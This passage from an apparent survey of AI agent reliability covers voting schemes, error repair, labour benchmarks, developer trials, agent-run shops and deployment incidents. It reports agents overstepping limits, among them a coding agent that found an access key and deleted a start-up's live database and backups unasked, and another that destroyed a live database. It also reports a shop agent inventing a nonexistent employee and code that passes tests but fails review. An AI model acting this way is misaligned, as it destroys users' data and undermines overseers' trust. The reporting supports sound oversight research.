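If long contexts and old mistakes cause errors, one remedy is to give the model almost no context. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that Apple's researchers had used against reasoning models. They chose 20 disks, which require 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought:

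1. Each call to the model contains the strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns one move and the position that results.
2. The system asks several times for the same move, until one answer has three more votes than any other.
3. It throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
4. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

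If an answer is right with probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model made an error in roughly one answer in 1,000. With k = 3, voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, which gives the whole run a 99.9% chance of having no errors, compared with effectively zero without voting. The system completed all the moves without an error. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs little more than twice as many calls.

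Voting helps only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers also tended to follow confused reasoning. Discarding both kinds made it less common for two votes on the same move to both be wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The method needs a task that divides cleanly into steps. In Hanoi, a short description of the disks contains everything that matters for the next move, so the system can forget the rest. In the login repair, the right edit depended on two files and an earlier test result, and nobody could have said beforehand which details a later step would need. The method also counts identical answers, which is easy with Hanoi moves but would not work for program edits, because two correct edits may have hardly a line in common. The experiment is strong evidence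 that unreliable steps can be combined into a reliable whole, but it did not test planning, because people supplied both the strategy and the division into steps.

The model must also usually get each step right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on checker jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, again with the strategy in the prompt. The model o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. On such moves, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes the right answer less likely to win. If the model is right 40% of the time, a required lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten only 2%. With 13 checkers on each side, voting on single moves never solved the puzzle in 50 runs.

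Complete isolation had prevented old errors from spreading but had also removed the information the model needed to repair new ones, so their remedy restores some of the context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, and a bad choice may lead to a contradiction that it can detect and correct. The system also counts predictions that started from the previous position. With these changes, it solved the 13-checker puzzle in 76% of runs.

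### Noticing an error and undoing it

Outside puzzles, smaller agents still repair few of their mistakes. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had Qwen3-8B do two sets of tool-use tasks and used GPT-5.6 Terra to find its errors. About 84% of runs contained at least one error. The agent went wrong in 19.5% of its steps and later repaired 19% of those errors. It repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that had any, and in only 3% of such runs on customer-service tasks. By the formula for repair, the rate of lasting errors drops from 19.5% to about 16% per step, so the chance of a run with no lasting errors halves every four steps instead of every three.

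Li and Cai trained the agent to recover from errors. After an error, they returned it to a saved point, added a hint from a stronger model, and rewarded it if the new attempt scored higher than the old one. They removed the hint before updating the weights so that the agent would learn to recover without it. Average results improved on both sets of tasks.

Reasoning models write out more attempts to correct themselves. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 21–55% of their responses, compared with 3–15% for similar models without reasoning training. But *FoE* (2026) reports that reflection removed only a very small share of the errors in reasoning models' chains of thought, and that models reflected less often and less deeply in later solutions to the same problem. This makes outside feedback valuable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents,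 concludes that finishing a long task depends increasingly on how the harness catches failures. In the large proof projects, for example, Lean rejected every invalid step.

The growth of time horizons shows that lasting errors have become much rarer in the strongest agents, but not why. Going from GPT-5's 137 minutes to a 40-hour week is a 17-fold increase, so on Ord's constant-rate model, failures per minute of human work must have fallen to about a seventeenth. Agents could be making fewer mistakes, or they could be making as many but repairing 94% of those that would previously have caused failure. An employer might care about the difference, because a mistake can affect other people before the agent repairs it.

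Errors are also harder to repair when they have changed something outside the conversation. Sinha and colleagues could fix a history by replacing wrong totals with right ones, but if an agent has deleted the wrong file, correcting the record does not bring the file back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested correcting the record and undoing the damage separately. It found that correcting only the record can do harm, presumably because the agent then has no reason to look for the damage. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) warns that an agent can revise its decisions and still be stuck in a state that its earlier actions created.

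Some harnesses save an agent's context and its environment together. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records matching checkpoints of both, so that the agent can return to a point before an error and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This suits a programming project, where the harness controls every file. But rewinding cannot recall an email that has already reached a customer, so the agent needs to catch any mistakes in an email before sending it.

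## Whether test results carry over to real work

Tests tend to leave out several features of real work, including actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Suppose a manager asks an agent to sort out the complaints about the spring sale. The request doesn't say whether to apologise, pay refunds or change the returns policy. Somebody in the warehouse may know why the parcels were late, and anyone who had worked at the firm for a year would know that one of the angry customers is the firm's biggest. No program can score the agent's replies, and if the agent refunds the wrong people, the firm may never recover the money.

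No single test covers everything real work involves. The closest tests use work that somebody has already paid for, or have the output judged by the people who would have to work with it. A few companies have gone further and had agents run real shops.

### Paid projects, with a professional's work to match

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

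An agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues considered scoring with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

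In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

| Results published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
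| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A score of 41.3% on 240 projects means 99 successes, and chance alone could move it by about 6 percentage points either way. Fable 5.2's lead is far larger than that, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart.

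Some of the rise since 2025 came from the harness. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Better vision and design skills may explain much of the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for 3D objects and animation, which are both common in the index, and the model's score on a chart-reading test rose from 44.8% to 73.4%.

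The Center also built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. On GPT-5.5, the automatic judge reported a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure. When one brief asked for a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and operating professional software is still one of agents' weakest skills. The automatic judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress.

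Even this index leaves out much of what makes freelance work difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. They also left out back-end programming, which agents might do rather well. A score of 41.3% is therefore not the share of all freelance work that agents can do.

It also doesn't show how much money a client would save, since the automation rate counts a $50 project and a $10,000 project equally. For this Mazeika and colleagues define a measure they call autoflation:

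autoflation = 1 − Σ min(c_H, c_AI) / Σ c_H

Here c_H is the professional's price for a project and c_AI is the agent's cost, which counts as infinite if the agent fails. Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for one project and $200 for another, and an agent fails at the large one but completes the small one for $50. The automation rate is 50%, but autoflation is 1 − 1,050/1,200, or 12.5%. This overstates the savings because the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking which attempts failed. If the agent also spent $50 on the large project, and checking each result cost $25, the client would save about 4%.

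### Why scores on similar work differ so much

In the same month that the best agent scored 2.5% on the index, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported in *GDPval* that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of industry experts. GDPval is OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work.

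The two results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that suits language models and is common to many professions, such as writing, web research and administration. Much of their index consists of design, audio and video. Their projects also take people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier tests, but length probably isn't the main reason for the low scores. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as human working time rose. Agents failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some artwork and programming that would have taken a person hours. The Center concluded that a time horizon makes no sense for this mixture of work.

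The standard for success also matters. If an agent meets each of a report's ten requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will average 90% on a test that awards a point for each requirement. But a client who needs all ten will accept only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its reports.

Anthropic gives current scores for two tests of office work. AutomationBench covers business workflows in which an agent must use several tools in sequence. AA-Briefcase covers knowledge work and has two scores, one from a rubric (a list of requirements) and one on the Elo scale, which ranks competitors by how often each beats the others.

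| Model | AutomationBench | AA-Briefcase, rubric | AA-Briefcase, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 61.5% | 1669 |

Scores on AutomationBench have risen quickly. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 17.4%, about a third of Fable 5.2's score.

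The AA-Briefcase scores show that a list of requirements can miss much of what makes one model's work better than another's. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are less than a percentage point apart on the rubric, but Opus 5.5 is 189 points ahead on Elo. On the usual Elo scale, that means it would win about three out of four direct comparisons.

### Code that passes its tests but not a review

Test suites are the most common automatic check on an agent's code. METR (2026) measured how closely they agree with maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for three open-source programs to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The benchmark's automatic grader had passed 265 of them. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

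METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. Because reviewers reject even some good human work, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were just verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem.

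The agents were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt and could not respond to the reviewer, whereas a human contributor normally could. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may well be out of date. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Automatic scores rose faster than the maintainers' scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

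Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them. This seems to have mattered less in METR's sample, where the maintainers would have accepted a change that had failed the tests for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

The faults that maintainers found are a predictable result of training with checkable rewards. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a messy solution that passes gets the same reward as a tidy one. All twelve tests passed at the end of the login repair, but a maintainer might still have asked why some expiry times were in seconds in the first place.

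### Experienced developers with and without AI

An agent that writes good code may not save its user time, because the user still has to explain the task, wait, and check the result. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

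METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) published results covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

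The later estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero change. METR believes the real benefit was larger because developers had begun to avoid trial work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

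One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20. Leaving out such tasks could make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks of 5 hours and two of 20 hours, and AI cuts the short ones to 4.5 hours each and the long ones to 2. AI then reduces the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial would measure a drop from 40 hours to 36, a saving of only 10%.

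Agents have also made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. A developer who runs three agents on three tasks for an hour could reasonably record either an hour or 20 minutes for each task. METR is redesigning the study for these reasons. In a progress report, METR (2026) still concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration". That seems likely, but the conclusion rests more on what the developers said and on the tasks they withheld than on the measured times.

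Asking people how much they gain from AI is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first date falls in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. The answers don't strictly contradict the trial, because they concern value rather than speed and come from different people. But METR's staff, who know the earlier findings best, gave lower estimates than any other group.

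### An agent in charge of a shop

Running a business involves most of what the other tests leave out, including customers who lie. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit. It could search the web, take notes, set prices, message customers and ask people at Andon Labs to restock the fridge.

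Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. Staff talked it into many discounts. One of them pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

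In the oddest failure, at the end of March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this or exactly how it ended.

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December update, reports that a later version of the agent did much better. This version ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. One of the most useful changes was a simple rule that it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The prices it quoted were then higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

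Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents used the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index tests was more helpful, perhaps because its job was to open the files and compare them with the brief.

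Dishonest or unusual requests still caused trouble. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee, Mihir, was now the chief executive. Anthropic says the agents needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of situations like these, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as an agent running a business with no human input.

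### Bigger shops and fifteen start-ups

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 and a company card to Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that by August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit.

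The dismissal in that headline is an example of context that builds up over months. Luna had written an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It issued warnings and arranged training but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. A co-founder of Andon Labs said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The policy was in Luna's files the whole time, which suggests that notes help an agent only if it regularly checks them.

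Another agent, Mona, seems to have made a better start running a café in Stockholm, though publicity may have brought in some of the customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the agent's first two weeks there. The San Francisco shop was still losing money in September, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a local news report.

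These agents all ran on older or mid-sized models. At the end of November, Andon Labs tested the newest ones. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, web hosting and email, and no human help. They could not contact strangers to find customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The models chose businesses such as same-day funeral programmes and messages from Santa. The results below are totals of the per-business figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

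| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra sold nothing but came first, because the ranking is based on profit and it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have ranked above all three, since they all lost money. Most new businesses run by people would also show a loss after 77 hours, so the losses are weak evidence of what the models could earn in a year. The sales are more informative. Fable 5.2 found 11 buyers in three days for products it had invented itself, a modest success at a task with no predetermined answer.

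### Deleted databases

An agent's mistakes can do more harm in ordinary business use than in a shop that a research company watches closely. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus was doing a routine task for a start-up called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent came across an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent then apologised.

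Nobody had asked the agent to touch the live database. PocketOS could have prevented the damage by keeping the key out of the code, or by not giving the key permission to delete anything. With backups the agent could not reach, the mistake would have been only an inconvenience.

In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database during a migration, a change to how the database stores its data. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the model had mistaken the live system for a test copy. The developer had given the model unrestricted rights, and the backups restored only part of the data. The plan was correct for a test database, but the model was wrong about the present state, s in Nau's formula. Better planning would not have prevented this mistake, but limiting the model's permissions to the test copy would have protected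 the live database.

A person watching the screen could have done little in either case, so actions like these need to be reviewed before the agent takes them. Nine seconds is hardly long enough to read a command and object to it, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code at more than 450 files a second.

Reports of such accidents also need some caution. In October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) covered disputed claims that an agent had wiped a Swedish reality series weeks before its premiere. Within five days the broadcaster, TV4, had denied them, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved. But Cyera sells security software, and nobody can calculate a failure rate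 without knowing how many agents were at work.

### What runs unattended and what people review

Agents probably do most of their unattended work in software. METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of all code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing programs, in early 2026. Developers in METR's trial often did something else while an agent worked. Anthropic now advertises Fable 5.2 as able to run loosely defined engineering work for days. A person usually still decides whether to accept the result.

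The shops divide the work in a similar way.

| Setting | What the agent does alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source programming | Writes and tests a change | Decide whether to accept it |
| Project Vend, later version | Finds suppliers, quotes prices, serves customers | Approve purchases, stock the shelves |
| Andon Labs' San Francisco shop | Chooses stock, sets prices and hours, picks staff | Employ the staff, review dismissals |
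| Andon Labs' online businesses | Everything, for 77 hours | Set the rules and a $1,000 limit |

These cases suggest that people let an agent work alone when somebody can reject its output later or a fixed budget limits the loss, and require a person's approval for steps that spend the company's money or end someone's job. Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone. These are individual cases, several of them experiments, so they can't show how common each arrangement is across firms.

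How routine a task sounds is a poor basis for the choice. The agent at PocketOS had a routine task, but it also had access to a key that could delete the company's data.
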